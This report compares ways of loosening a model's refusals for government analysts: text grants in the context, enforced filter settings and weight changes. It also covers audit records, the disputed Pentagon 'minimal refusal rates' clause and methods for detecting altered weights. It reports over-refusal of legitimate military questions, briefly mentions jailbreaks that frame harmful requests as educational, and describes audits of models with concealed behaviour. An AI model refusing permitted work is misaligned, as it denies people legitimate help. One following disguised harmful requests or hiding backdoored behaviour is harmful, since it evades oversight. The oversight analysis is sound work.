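# Auditing and Revoking AI Permissions for Government Users: Context Grants Compared with Modified Model Weights

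## Two ways to widen what a model will do for a government user

Military and intelligence agencies get much of their artificial intelligence from companies that sell the same technology to the public. These companies train their large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, to decline some requests, including many about weapons, explosives and the methods of armed groups. An agency that regularly works on those subjects will eventually ask for a model that declines fewer requests.

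A company can widen what a model will do for a government user in two ways. It can leave the model unchanged and grant a permission for particular users and requests, or it can change the model's weights. An analyst may be unable to tell which method the company chose, since both can produce the same useful text. The choice matters more to the supervisor who must account for who received what, and to the official who must end the arrangement when it is no longer needed.

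### How a model comes to answer or refuse

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any text. Developers set the weights by running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting them a little at a time until its predictions improve. They then continue training with smaller, chosen sets of examples that shape how the model deals with people. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, so all users share the same weights and nothing they type changes them.

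The context does differ between requests. It is everything the model is given, including the question, the conversation so far, and any attached documents. It usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator of the service places before the user's words. A system prompt might restrict the model to tax questions or tell it that the user is a nurse. The model cannot check whether the user is a nurse. The statement is just more text, which makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

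"Likelier" is meant literally. Models produce responses by sampling from a probability distribution and not by following predefined rules, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a court filing against the US government, so the same model can give two different responses to the same prompt. A compact notation helps with this. Write

p(y | x, c; w)

for the probability that a model gives the response y when the request is x, the context carries the grant c, and the weights are w. The request x includes the ordinary documents and instructions that come with it; c stands only for words that convey a permission. Where there is no such permission, c drops out and the expression becomes p(y | x; w). A model whose developers have changed the weights after the approved version has weights w′ instead of w.

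A refusal is a response in which the model declines all or part of a request. The refusal rate for a request is the sum of p over every possible y that is a refusal. If the rate is 0.4, four attempts in ten will fail on average, and an analyst who tries again may get through.

Models usually learn to refuse through refusal training, which Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, a paper on limiting what models can do. Developers show the model examples of harmful requests together with refusals, and the model generalises to requests it has not seen before. It can generalise too far and decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Siddiqui and colleagues also stress that this training mostly suppresses a capability rather than removing it, which is why a permission can work at all. A model that declines to explain a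 fuze may still have the knowledge in its weights. If its developers had successfully kept the whole subject out of the training text, no permission could supply that knowledge.

The provider also runs a safety stack, a separate system of filters, monitors and rules in ordinary software around the model. One filter may scan the request before it reaches the model, and another may scan the response before it reaches the user. When a user gets nothing useful, either the model may have declined or a filter may have blocked the request or response, and the remedy for one does not fix the other.

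### Why agencies meet refusals in legitimate work

The most detailed figures come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for military use and so has a stake in the results. They had US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, write 221 questions that soldiers would realistically ask, and put the questions to 31 public models. They sorted the unhelpful replies into four kinds: refusals on grounds of safety or policy; deflections, in which the model changes the subject or stays vague; admissions that the model lacks the information; and blank replies, which the researchers attribute, presumably correctly, to filters outside the model.

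DeepSeek R1 did best, answering 66.7% of the questions. GPT 5 Nano answered 1.5%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% outright. The subject matter alone cannot explain such a wide spread; the makers evidently set very different limits on what their models will answer.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often a typical soldier meets a refusal, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a military benchmark of a different design, Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest refusal rate of any model, at 1.7%, or nine questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of the veterans' questions but only 1.3% of those in *ARMOR 2025*. Models seem to answer most military questions and to refuse mainly on a narrow range of topics. *ARMOR 2025* found refusals in high-stakes questions about when troops may open fire or how they must handle detainees. An analyst who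 works only on such topics will therefore notice refusals every day, though a logistics clerk might never notice them.

Agencies have run into this outside of tests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The episode appears in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling on Anthropic's suit.

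Where a refusal comes from determines whether a filter setting can change it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6% of the veterans' questions, refused 33.5%, deflected 6.5% and returned a blank for 12.8%. If a military deployment switched off whatever caused the blanks, and every blank became an answer, the model would still answer only 59.4%. The refusals and deflections, 40% of all replies, came from the model itself, so no filter setting would change them. With gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, there was no filter to switch off. It returned no blanks and refused 97% of the time.

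### Three places where latitude can be added

The first way is to change the context. A permission grant is a recorded decision that a named user or group may get behaviour that the model or its filters otherwise refuse. A text grant does this by telling the model, in its context, what the user may have. In the notation, it adds c and leaves w unchanged, so it changes the odds of a refusal without guaranteeing an answer. How much the odds change depends on how training taught the model to treat such statements. Siddiqui and colleagues separate soft limits, where the same request may be proper in a classroom and improper elsewhere, from hard limits that should hold in every context, such as detailed help in making a pathogen more lethal. A text grant can work on the soft limits. Like any argument from context, it can be abused, and attackers have long got past refusals by presenting harmful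 requests as educational. A text grant is useful only if the operator's software, not the user, decides whose requests carry it.

The software around the model can also give users more latitude. An enforced setting is a permission grant that changes a filter, or opens a tool or a document store, for particular accounts. The software applies it identically on every request, regardless of how the model interprets it, but it cannot make the model answer a request the model refuses.

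The third place is the weights. A weight change is any alteration to the weights of the approved version, through further training (fine-tuning) or direct editing of the numbers. It produces a new model with its own distribution, p(y | x; w′), and can give that model latitude without any words in the context. Not every weight change does so. Further training on military material taught EdgeRunner's own 20B model, a version of gpt-oss-20b, the subject without reducing its refusals. It answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same share as the original.

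Siddiqui and colleagues divide the field a little differently, into control through training data, weights, and the deployed system, and they put the system prompt in the last group with filters and audits. For tracing a permission, it is better to separate the system prompt from the filters, because a filter either passes a request or blocks it, while a sentence in a system prompt only changes how likely the model is to comply. Training data affects users only through the weights it produces.

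Anthropic's usage policy, the terms its customers accept, has a government version with fewer restrictions. It permits foreign intelligence analysis, for example, which the civilian terms forbid. These terms determine what an agency may ask for, but they don't change what the model will do. It will keep refusing until somebody changes the context, the filters or the weights.

### Two arrangements in use

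Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security customers and announced in June 2025. The Department of Defense, which the US government has called the Department of War since September 2025, had already been using them for some months. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic was the first company to supply custom models to national security customers. Anthropic's announcement listed several improvements, including a better understanding of intelligence documents and of languages that matter to national security. The one relevant to permissions is that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

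Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it had achieved this. In its complaint, it mentions "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", and six paragraphs later describes Claude Gov as less prone to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis, but it does not connect the two statements. The blog post *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* summarises a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy of Anthropic, according to which the company first fine-tuned its Claude Sonnet model for the classified setting, using staff with security clearances, and later developed Claude Gov. Ramasamy compared changing a model's weights or guardrails to changing the recipe of a cake already on the table. Neither the diner nor the chef can do that, so the kitchen has to bake another. At least part of Claude Gov's lower refusal rate most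 likely comes from its weights, but this is an inference.

Claude Gov also differs from the commercial Claude in its safeguards. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial Claude runs with safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores and cannot intervene. The government version therefore has looser safeguards, a looser usage policy and, very probably, different weights. Someone who sees only that Claude Gov answers a question the commercial Claude declines cannot tell which of these is responsible.

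The Pentagon is reducing its use of Claude Gov. By September 2026 it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other vendors, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move stems from a dispute over usage terms, in which an appeals court most recently ruled for the government (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Civilian agencies still buy Claude, now under a discount agreement of 27 October (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*).

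OpenAI presented its own arrangement as the opposite case. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 February and expanded on 2 March, describes a cloud-only service for classified work on which OpenAI runs the safety stack itself. The company said that it was not supplying "“guardrails off” or non-safety trained models", and that it remained unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. It added that other laboratories had cut back their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a competitor's description, but the court's account of Claude Gov partly supports it.

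Taken literally, OpenAI's promise excludes only a model with no filters and a model without safety training. It would still allow a model with full safety training and some extra training on military documents, or a filter with a more permissive threshold for named accounts. OpenAI has a separate product on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* describes it as a custom version of ChatGPT, and "custom" can refer to a change in any of the three places.

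### Six analysts for ninety days

In a hypothetical case, a unit of forty analysts shares one model. Six of them are assigned for 90 days to work through documents captured from an armed group, including drawings of rocket motors, notes on fuzes and handouts for training recruits. They want the model to translate the papers, work out what a device would do and how far it would fly, and flag what could kill the disposal team sent to dismantle it. The work is legitimate and defensive, but the model often refuses because the wording of the requests alone is hard to distinguish from that of someone trying to build the rocket.

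With a text grant, the agency's software adds a paragraph to the context of every request from the six users. The paragraph states that the user belongs to the weapons-document team and may receive technical analysis of captured material until a given date, but not advice on improving the devices. The other thirty-four use the same weights without the paragraph. The six should see fewer refusals, but probably not zero, and the model may refuse to explain a page one day and explain it the next.

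With an enforced setting, the software stores a list of six accounts and an end date, and it always skips the weapons filter for those accounts until that date. This helps only with requests that the filter was blocking, and on the Claude 4.5 Sonnet figures above, those would be the smaller part of the problem. An agency would probably use both kinds of grant.

To change the weights, engineers gather weapons documents with full analyses and train the model on them until it answers such questions reliably. They save the result as a new checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment. The advantage is reliability, but p(y | x; w′) contains no term for who is asking. If the unit replaces its model with the new one, all forty analysts get the added latitude, including thirty-four who never needed it. The unit could instead run two models and route the other six analysts to the changed one, but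 that requires a list of accounts in the software, which the enforced setting also relies on. An adapter, a small separate set of weights that engineers can add to a model and remove, reduces the storage the second model needs, but somebody still has to decide whose requests go through it.

| Approach | The six analysts, days 1–90 | The other thirty-four | Day 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text grant | Weights w, with grant c in the context | Weights w, no grant | Software stops inserting c |
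| Enforced setting | Weights w, weapons filter off | Weights w, weapons filter on | Software drops six accounts from its list |
| Weight change, one shared model | Weights w′ | Weights w′ | Operator restores w for all forty |
| Weight change, two models | Weights w′ | Weights w | Operator retires w′ and returns the six to w |

Suppose an inspector visits the unit a year later. She will want to know what record shows that six people had this latitude, who approved it and when it ended. She may ask to see the grant, or the changed model, to work out what it allowed. A good inspector would also ask how the agency tested the arrangement beforehand, both on weapons documents and on everything else the forty analysts use the model for. She would ask whether the latitude stayed with the six people, the captured papers and the 90 days, and whether someone then withdrew it from every account and every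 copy.

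## What each approach leaves on record

Agencies have long kept access-control records for restricted files and databases. An inspector can learn from each record which user has a permission, the reason for it, which officials authorised it and the dates it is valid. A permission grant for an AI model can be recorded in the same way, as long as the record also includes the exact words or setting that the software applies.

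### The entry for one analyst

Each of the six analysts gets a separate entry. For the analyst with account A17, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Account A17, personal |
| Permission | Technical analysis of captured weapons documents; no advice on improving the devices |
| Purpose | Translation and assessment of one named set of papers, for the disposal team |
| Issuer | Head of the weapons-document team |
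| Approval | Unit security officer, signed 26 February |
| Start and expiry | 1 March to 29 May |
| Text applied | Paragraph WD-3, full wording attached |
| Setting applied | Weapons filter off |
| Model | Approved version, weights w |

Most of these fields follow *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the entry on accounts, AC-2, NIST tells an organisation to specify its authorised users, their groups and roles, and the privileges of each account. The organisation must also require approval before anyone creates an account and consider intended use when authorising access. A minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 left these rules unchanged.

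The catalogue leaves many details for the organisation to fill in, such as who approves requests and how often somebody reviews the accounts. Two agencies can therefore both comply with AC-2 and keep very different records, since one might review its grants every week and the other every year.

The entry is for one person because shared accounts are hard to audit. NIST asks organisations to consider the lack of accountability before allowing them. If the six analysts all signed in as "weapons team", the inspector could tell that the team had the permission but not which analyst had used it.

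The last field has no real counterpart in ordinary access control. Permission to open a file means the same thing after a software upgrade, but the effect of a text grant may change with a new model, because the paragraph c shifts the odds of an answer only in combination with particular weights. Agencies may not control when those weights change. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the company's government application typically receives new models shortly after their commercial release. A 90-day grant could easily span such a release, and the unit would then be using a paragraph it had tried out on a different model.

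### From sign-in to setting

The record has an effect only if software checks it when a request arrives. The standard description of how this works is NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). An attribute is any recorded characteristic of a user, a file or the situation, such as a team, a classification or the time of day.

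Suppose the analyst uploads a drawing of a rocket motor on 14 April. The sign-in service has already authenticated her by checking that the account is hers. Hu and colleagues distinguish authentication from authorisation, the decision to permit or deny access.

Her request then reaches a policy enforcement point, software that sits between the users and the model. The enforcement point passes the request to a policy decision point, which applies the agency's rule. The decision point gets facts such as her team and the date from a policy information point, which in practice could be a staff directory and a clock. Depending on the decision, the enforcement point either adds the paragraph and turns off the weapons filter or does neither. Officials write, test and store the rules through a fourth component, the policy administration point.

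The rule for the six analysts is short. Write T for the set of six accounts, and t₀ and t₁ for the first and last moments of the grant. For a user u at time t,

g(u, t) = 1 if u ∈ T and t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁, and 0 otherwise.

When g is 1, the software inserts the paragraph and the response comes from p(y | x, c; w). When g is 0, the response comes from p(y | x; w), as it does for the other thirty-four analysts. The agency could add a third condition, for example that the request includes a document tagged "captured".

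Older systems decide on access only once, when an administrator adds a user to a list. Hu and colleagues warn that users accumulate privileges if nobody removes them from these lists. With a rule like the one above, the software checks access at each request, so access ends on the set date even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

The enforcement point fully applies an enforced setting, but for a text grant it controls only whether the paragraph is added to the model's context, and the model may still refuse.

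A text grant also exists in two versions, and the record should include both. Hu and colleagues distinguish natural language policy, which is written in ordinary words, from digital policy, which a machine can execute. They caution that ordinary words may be ambiguous and hard to turn into code. The agency's software uses the digital rule, which consists of accounts and dates. The model gets the ordinary words, "technical analysis" and "not advice on improving the devices", and no code defines the boundary between them. An inspector who has only the digital rule can tell who received the paragraph but not what it allowed them to do.

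A military or intelligence agency may not have to follow NIST's standards and guidelines. Hu and colleagues note that they do not apply to national security systems unless the federal officials with authority over those systems expressly approve.

### Logs and transcripts

An access-control record lists what a user may do, but to find out whether she did it, the inspector needs the audit log, where the system records events as they happen. NIST requires each entry to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. For the rocket-motor drawing, the entry might read "request to the model, 14 April at 09:12, the unit's model server, workstation 8, completed, A17."

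That entry does not mention the grant. NIST lists the access rule the system invoked among the details an organisation may add, so the agency has to decide to include it. Without it, the inspector would have to match the times in the log against the dates of the grant, and could not tell whether the software had inserted the paragraph.

The outcome of a request is harder to log for a language model than for a file. The software can record a block when a filter stops a request. But a refusal written by the model is logged as a completed request, like any other reply, unless the agency runs another program to sort replies into answers and refusals.

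Logs also need protection from tampering. NIST warns that people with special access to a system may alter the log when they are the subject of the audit. The catalogue's remedies include storing the log on a separate machine, writing it to media that cannot be overwritten, and requiring two people to agree to any deletion. For approvals, NIST has a separate control on non-repudiation, which calls for evidence strong enough that an official cannot later deny having approved something. A digital signature usually provides this evidence.

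The user's name can be lost when a request passes from one organisation to another. NIST notes that often only the first system records the individual, while later systems record that the request came from an authorised person. If a company runs the model for the agency, its log may identify only the agency's account. Identifying the user then requires joining the two logs, and the agency and the company need to agree beforehand on how to do that.

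Even with a complete and well-protected log, the inspector can establish only that a permitted user sent a request and that the model replied. She cannot tell whether the reply explained how a fuze works, which the grant allows, or how to build a more reliable one, which it does not. For that she needs the transcript, the full text of the request and the reply. She cannot recreate it later by sending the same request again, because the reply may well differ.

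NIST treats recording transcripts as a separate capability, called session audit, to be used only in defined circumstances, such as suspicion of a particular person. It tells organisations to consult lawyers and privacy officials about it. An agency could reasonably treat having a grant as one of those circumstances and record every session that carries one. That would limit recording to six people for 90 days.

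The transcripts would still be dangerous to keep. They would contain the captured papers, perhaps including the names in them, and the model's clear explanations of how each device works. A thief might find the transcripts more useful than the original drawings, so the agency has to restrict access to them at least as tightly as it restricts the grant.

### What Claude for Government records

Claude for Government is Anthropic's application for federal, state and local agencies. It runs in an environment with FedRAMP High authorisation, the strictest tier of the US government's approval scheme for unclassified cloud services. It is separate from the Claude Gov models for classified networks, although Anthropic lists a classified version of the application as in pilot.

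According to Anthropic, administrators choose which models each user can access. Those settings would give a unit running two models the list of accounts it needs. If one model's weights were modified to make it more permissive, an administrator could give that model to six people and withhold it from thirty-four.

Anthropic's *Security and data handling* describes further settings that let administrators make each tool, such as web search or a connection to another system, require approval on every call, run without approval, or be unavailable. Users cannot override these settings. The settings apply to whole tools, so an agency cannot approve one shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system) and forbid another. These enforced settings can give the model access to a folder of captured papers without making it more willing to discuss them.

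The application spreads its records over several places:

| Record | Contents | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance API | Sign-ins, role changes, keys, seats, configuration | Anthropic's service, for 30 days |
| Request metadata | Details of each model request, without its content | Anthropic's service |
| Telemetry export | Tool, outcome, duration and approval status of each tool call | A collector that the agency chooses |
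| Local audit log | Tool use, permission decisions, file operations | The user's device |
| Transcripts | The conversation | The user's device |

The Compliance API is a feed of administrative events that an agency's security software can collect. When an administrator changes someone's role, the entry includes the identities of both the administrator and the user, which is much of what an access-control record needs. When Anthropic's staff or systems act on the agency's behalf, the entry shows only that Anthropic acted and, by design, omits individual names. The feed never includes conversation content.

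The feed covers only the most recent 30 days, and Anthropic warns that a collector that falls further behind cannot recover the missed events. Our inspector, looking back a year, would therefore depend on the agency having copied the events at least every 30 days. A tenant administrator, who is in charge of the whole installation, can also turn the feed off.

The transcripts are less well protected. Anthropic stores them only on the user's workstation and suggests that agencies back up the folder if they need to preserve the history. If nobody backed it up and the unit has since replaced the six workstations, the transcripts are gone. While they exist, they are on machines used by the people under inspection, which NIST's advice on separate storage is meant to avoid. The design prevents Anthropic from reading the conversations, a clear advantage for an agency that handles weapons papers,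 but it leaves the agency responsible for preserving the evidence.

The commercial Claude Enterprise product gives the customer more central records. Owners can export audit logs for the past 180 days. These logs identify chats only by number, but the most senior owners can export the inputs and outputs separately. The commercial version of the Compliance API can include conversation content. Anthropic advises customers to set up recording before members get access, because nobody can fill in gaps later. The commercial feed also has an event type for when Anthropic employees access customer data for a permitted reason.

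### The record of a weight change

When engineers change the weights for the six analysts, the paperwork describes how they made a file. A careful record would contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Approved version, weights w, with hash |
| Training data | 4,000 weapons documents with full analyses, their sources, and a hash of the set |
| Settings | Number of passes through the data, size of each adjustment, version of the training software |
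| People | Engineers who ran the training; official who approved it |
| Result | New checkpoint, weights w′, with hash and signature |
| Deployment | Servers that load w′, with dates |

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a standard procedure calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 procedure produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. The chance that some other file happens to match is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. An operator can therefore hash the file on the server and, if the result matches the record, be practically certain that it is the approved checkpoint.

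Anyone can calculate a file's hash, so a hash alone does not show who approved the file. To record the approval, the official signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Hu and colleagues describe a similar method for the labels on a protected file. The software hashes each label and signs the whole collection of hashes. If the signature later fails, comparing the separate hashes shows which label changed. Engineers could do the same for a training record by hashing the base checkpoint, the data, the settings and the result and having the official sign the set, so that nobody could later swap the data file without detection.

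An inspector can't learn from any of this how the model behaves. Changing one of the model's billions of weights in its last decimal place would almost certainly leave its behavior the same, but the hash would be entirely different. Training the model to answer every question about explosives would also change the hash completely, and nobody could tell from the two hashes which change was the serious one.

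The record's accuracy also depends on the engineers' honesty about the training data. If they added 500 training examples on an unrelated subject and didn't list them, every hash in the record would still match. An inspector could repeat the training and compare the weights, but training at this scale rarely produces exactly the same weights twice, so a mismatch would be weak evidence that examples had been left out.

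The larger difference from the access-control record is that this record lists no users. The inspector can learn who approved w′ and when the servers loaded it. If all forty analysts shared the model, everyone who could sign in had this latitude, and no entry in the audit log separates the six from the rest. If the unit ran two models, she can identify who had the latitude from the list of accounts whose requests went to w′. That list is an access-control record, so this arrangement needs both kinds of record.

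The company that trained the model will usually hold the training record. An agency that buys a finished model can inspect the record only if the company agrees to share it, and the public will rarely see it.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

One Pentagon contract document came close to specifying a model by how seldom it refuses. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on files the news organisation obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One of them, a version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract numbered P00003, listed testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the deliverables. It defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

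The paperwork did not describe the national security problems or the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing. A rate cannot supply that information. If q(x) is the share of requests that are of type x, and r(x) is the refusal rate for that type, the overall rate is

R = Σ q(x) r(x), summed over all types of request.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 50 ask how to improve a captured weapon and 950 are harmless. A model that refuses exactly those 50 has a refusal rate of 5%, and so does a model that helps with all 50 and refuses 50 harmless requests. A model that refuses nothing has the lowest rate, so it fits the word "minimal" best, even though it gives the six analysts help that their grant forbids.

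A refusal rate depends as much on the mix of requests as on the model. DeepSeek R1 refused about twenty times as often on the Army veterans' questions as on the ARMOR 2025 benchmark. The definition uses the word "minimal" without giving a number or a set of test questions, so an inspector with the finished model could not decide whether it met the definition.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase likely meant little or no safeguards on the model. It could also mean only that the model over-refuses less. The phrase does not specify a method either, although "refinement" suggests further training more than a paragraph in the context.

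Whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause is disputed, but some evidence suggests that it did. The Intercept asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contracts and no drafts, and none of the released files is marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed to the reporters that the version with the clause was the final one.

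Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the language in an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the signed agreement did not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson made a narrower claim, that the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, which leaves out contracts that are no longer active. Neither side gave the reporters the full contract. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles.

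On this evidence, the Pentagon asked for the clause, since OpenAI itself says so. OpenAI's account of what happened next is specific and plausible, but only the signed text could prove it. The dispute would have been easy to settle if the 6 February document had contained a hash of the text the parties were approving, because the government's lawyers could have checked their unredacted copy against it before responding.

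A later contract does not resolve the question. On 27 February, OpenAI and the Pentagon extended their agreement to classified networks. The new contract has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The government also redacted a whole section on "System Oversight", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The files the reporters received on Google's and xAI's agreements contain no such section.

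OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept maintains that the wording ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. Even so, an inspector could compare a transcript with a list of forbidden uses and judge whether the use was allowed, which she could not do with a refusal rate.

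## Reading a permission and reading a weight change

Once the inspector knows who had the extra latitude, she has to work out what it allowed. If the unit used a text grant, she can read paragraph WD-3. If the unit changed the weights, she has a checkpoint containing several billion numbers and a record of how engineers made it. People who prefer grants usually argue that she can understand the paragraph and cannot understand the checkpoint. In steps, the argument runs:

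1. Officials write a text grant in plain language.
2. A weight change gives new values to billions of numbers.
3. A reviewer can read plain language but cannot read billions of numbers.
4. So a reviewer can list what the grant does, but cannot list what the weight change does.

All three statements are true. More time would not help the reviewer with the third, because a single weight means nothing by itself. But the training data behind a weight change can be read. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that this data can give a sense of how a model might have changed, although developers often do not release it or have too much of it to go through. At ten minutes each, the 4,000 weapons documents in our hypothetical record would take one reviewer about 17 working weeks. She would then know what the engineers taught the model,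 but not everything it learned, since narrow training sometimes changes behaviour on subjects that the documents do not cover.

The weakest part of the argument is the last step, which assumes that anyone who can read a text also knows its effects.

### Two lines and two reviewers

Suppose that the whole of WD-3 is two lines long:

> The user may receive technical analysis of captured weapons documents until 29 May.
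> Do not give advice on improving the devices.

Two reviewers can both understand the wording of a grant and still disagree about what it permits. Suppose an analyst uploads a page of the armed group's test notes and asks why so many of its rockets failed to ignite. A reviewer from the disposal team thinks the grant covers this, because a rocket that failed to ignite is still dangerous and the people who have to move it need to know what went wrong. A reviewer from the security office thinks the grant forbids it, because anyone who knows why a device failed knows most of what is needed to fix it.

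They would also disagree about translation. One captured page contains the group's proposals for a better design. The first reviewer sees an ordinary document to translate. The second points out that the model would be writing advice on improving the devices, in clear English, for anyone with access to the transcript.

So two competent people can produce different lists of what the grant permits, and the model may not follow either, because the grant only changes how likely the model is to answer. The lines might also affect its answers on subjects they do not mention. For instance, a model told that its user works on weapons documents could become more forthcoming about surveillance. The reviewers could not rule that out by reading the grant; they would have to send the model requests and study the replies.

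Because the text is readable, they can still discover their disagreement before anyone uses the grant, and settle it by adding a third line: "Explaining why a device failed is permitted." A year later, the inspector can compare the three lines with a transcript and judge whether a reply was permitted. No one can find the place in a checkpoint that determines whether explaining the failed rockets is permitted.

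The official who approves w′ can write the same three lines in the approval, which would give the inspector the same standard for judging transcripts. But those lines have no effect on the model. When an official rewrites a text grant, the model gets the new wording with the next request, whereas rewriting the approval for w′ leaves the model's behavior unchanged, and the approval may then describe a model that the unit does not have.

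A reviewer who reads a grant also learns only about c, not w. If the approved version has odd or unwanted behaviour, the grant leaves it in place. The unit is relying on whatever checks it made when it approved w. After a weight change, it has to work out again what the model does, and researchers have developed several ways to learn part of this from the weights themselves.

### That a model changed, and where

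An official may want to know whether a model changed, where it changed, or what it will now do. Evidence that answers one of these questions is often poor evidence for the others.

If the unit has both checkpoints, it can settle whether the model changed by comparing their hashes. To find out where, it can subtract. A language model stores its weights in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers, arranged in a stack of layers. For each matrix W in the approved version and its counterpart W′ in the new one, engineers calculate

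ΔW = W′ − W.

ΔW is zero for every matrix that training left unchanged, so a reviewer might learn that the engineers altered only twelve matrices, all in the middle layers. That finding is precise, but it doesn't help the reviewer decide whether the model will now explain a fuze to all forty analysts.

Subtraction can even show large changes where the behaviour has not changed at all. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, set out many of the ways in which different weights can make up the same model. One of them involves attention, the part of each layer that determines which earlier words bear on the current one. Two of its matrices, Q and K, affect the result only through the product QKᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Take any invertible matrix G, replace Q with QG, and replace K with K(G⁻¹)ᵀ. The new product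 is

QG · G⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ,

which is the old one. Every number in both matrices may be different, yet the model gives every response with the same probability as before.

Some customers will have only the changed checkpoint and no original to compare it with. Wolanowsky and colleagues tested whether a second neural network could detect the change from the weights alone. They trained 4,000 small language models on Shakespeare, then trained half of them further on Wikipedia, which altered a random selection of their matrices. Their best network could tell whether a model had received the further training 86% of the time. Simpler networks that treated the weights as one long list were right 50% of the time, which is chance. A related network classified individual weights in the retrained models as altered or untouched with 95% accuracy, compared with about 76% for labeling every weight untouched.

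An 86% success rate means about 28 wrong verdicts on 100 changed and 100 unchanged models, which is too many to support an accusation. The tested models had 3 to 5 million weights, whereas a 20B model such as EdgeRunner's has at least 4,000 times as many. All the further training was also of one kind, so the network may have learned to recognise only the effect of training a Shakespeare model on Wikipedia. Practically every commercial model has had further training after its first stage. The inspector needs to know whether someone changed the model after an official approved it, and the method was not designed to detect that.

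The size of a change is not much of a guide either. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, audited models that anyone can download and that operate software tools. They compared a model with a concealed behaviour against a clean twin, trained in the same way on the same data without the examples that taught the behaviour. For each matrix, they measured how far the spread of weight values had moved from the original model:

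D = maximum over v of |F′(v) − F(v)|,

where F(v) is the share of weights below the value v in the original and F′(v) is the same share after training. They then took the largest D anywhere in the model.

| Model size | Clean twin | Model with the concealed behaviour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The concealed behaviour changed the weights at both model sizes, but the change can be identified only by comparing each model with its clean twin. The clean 8B model's weights moved about four times as far as those of the 4B model with the concealed behaviour, so a fixed threshold would have flagged the wrong model. As Pallakonda and colleagues write, "movement alone means nothing". Standard tests of safety and factual accuracy did not reliably separate the models, and on one safety test the models with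 the concealed behaviour scored higher than their twins.

This kind of audit could help with a problem that hashes cannot solve. If the inspector suspects that the engineers added 500 undeclared examples to their 4,000 documents, she could ask the company to train a twin on the declared documents only and compare how far each model moved. This comparison does not require the two sets of weights to match. But the concealed examples made up half of the training data in the experiment and would make up only 11% here (500 of 4,500), so the difference might be too small to notice. She would also have to trust the company's account of how it trained w′. If w′ had moved further than the twin, she would have reason to think the record was incomplete, but she would not know what was missing.

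### From a difference to a list of words

Researchers use model diffing, which means comparing two versions of a model, to find out how their behaviour differs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes the main methods as variations on three steps: an auditor compares the two models, extracts the strongest parts of the difference, and decodes those parts into words.

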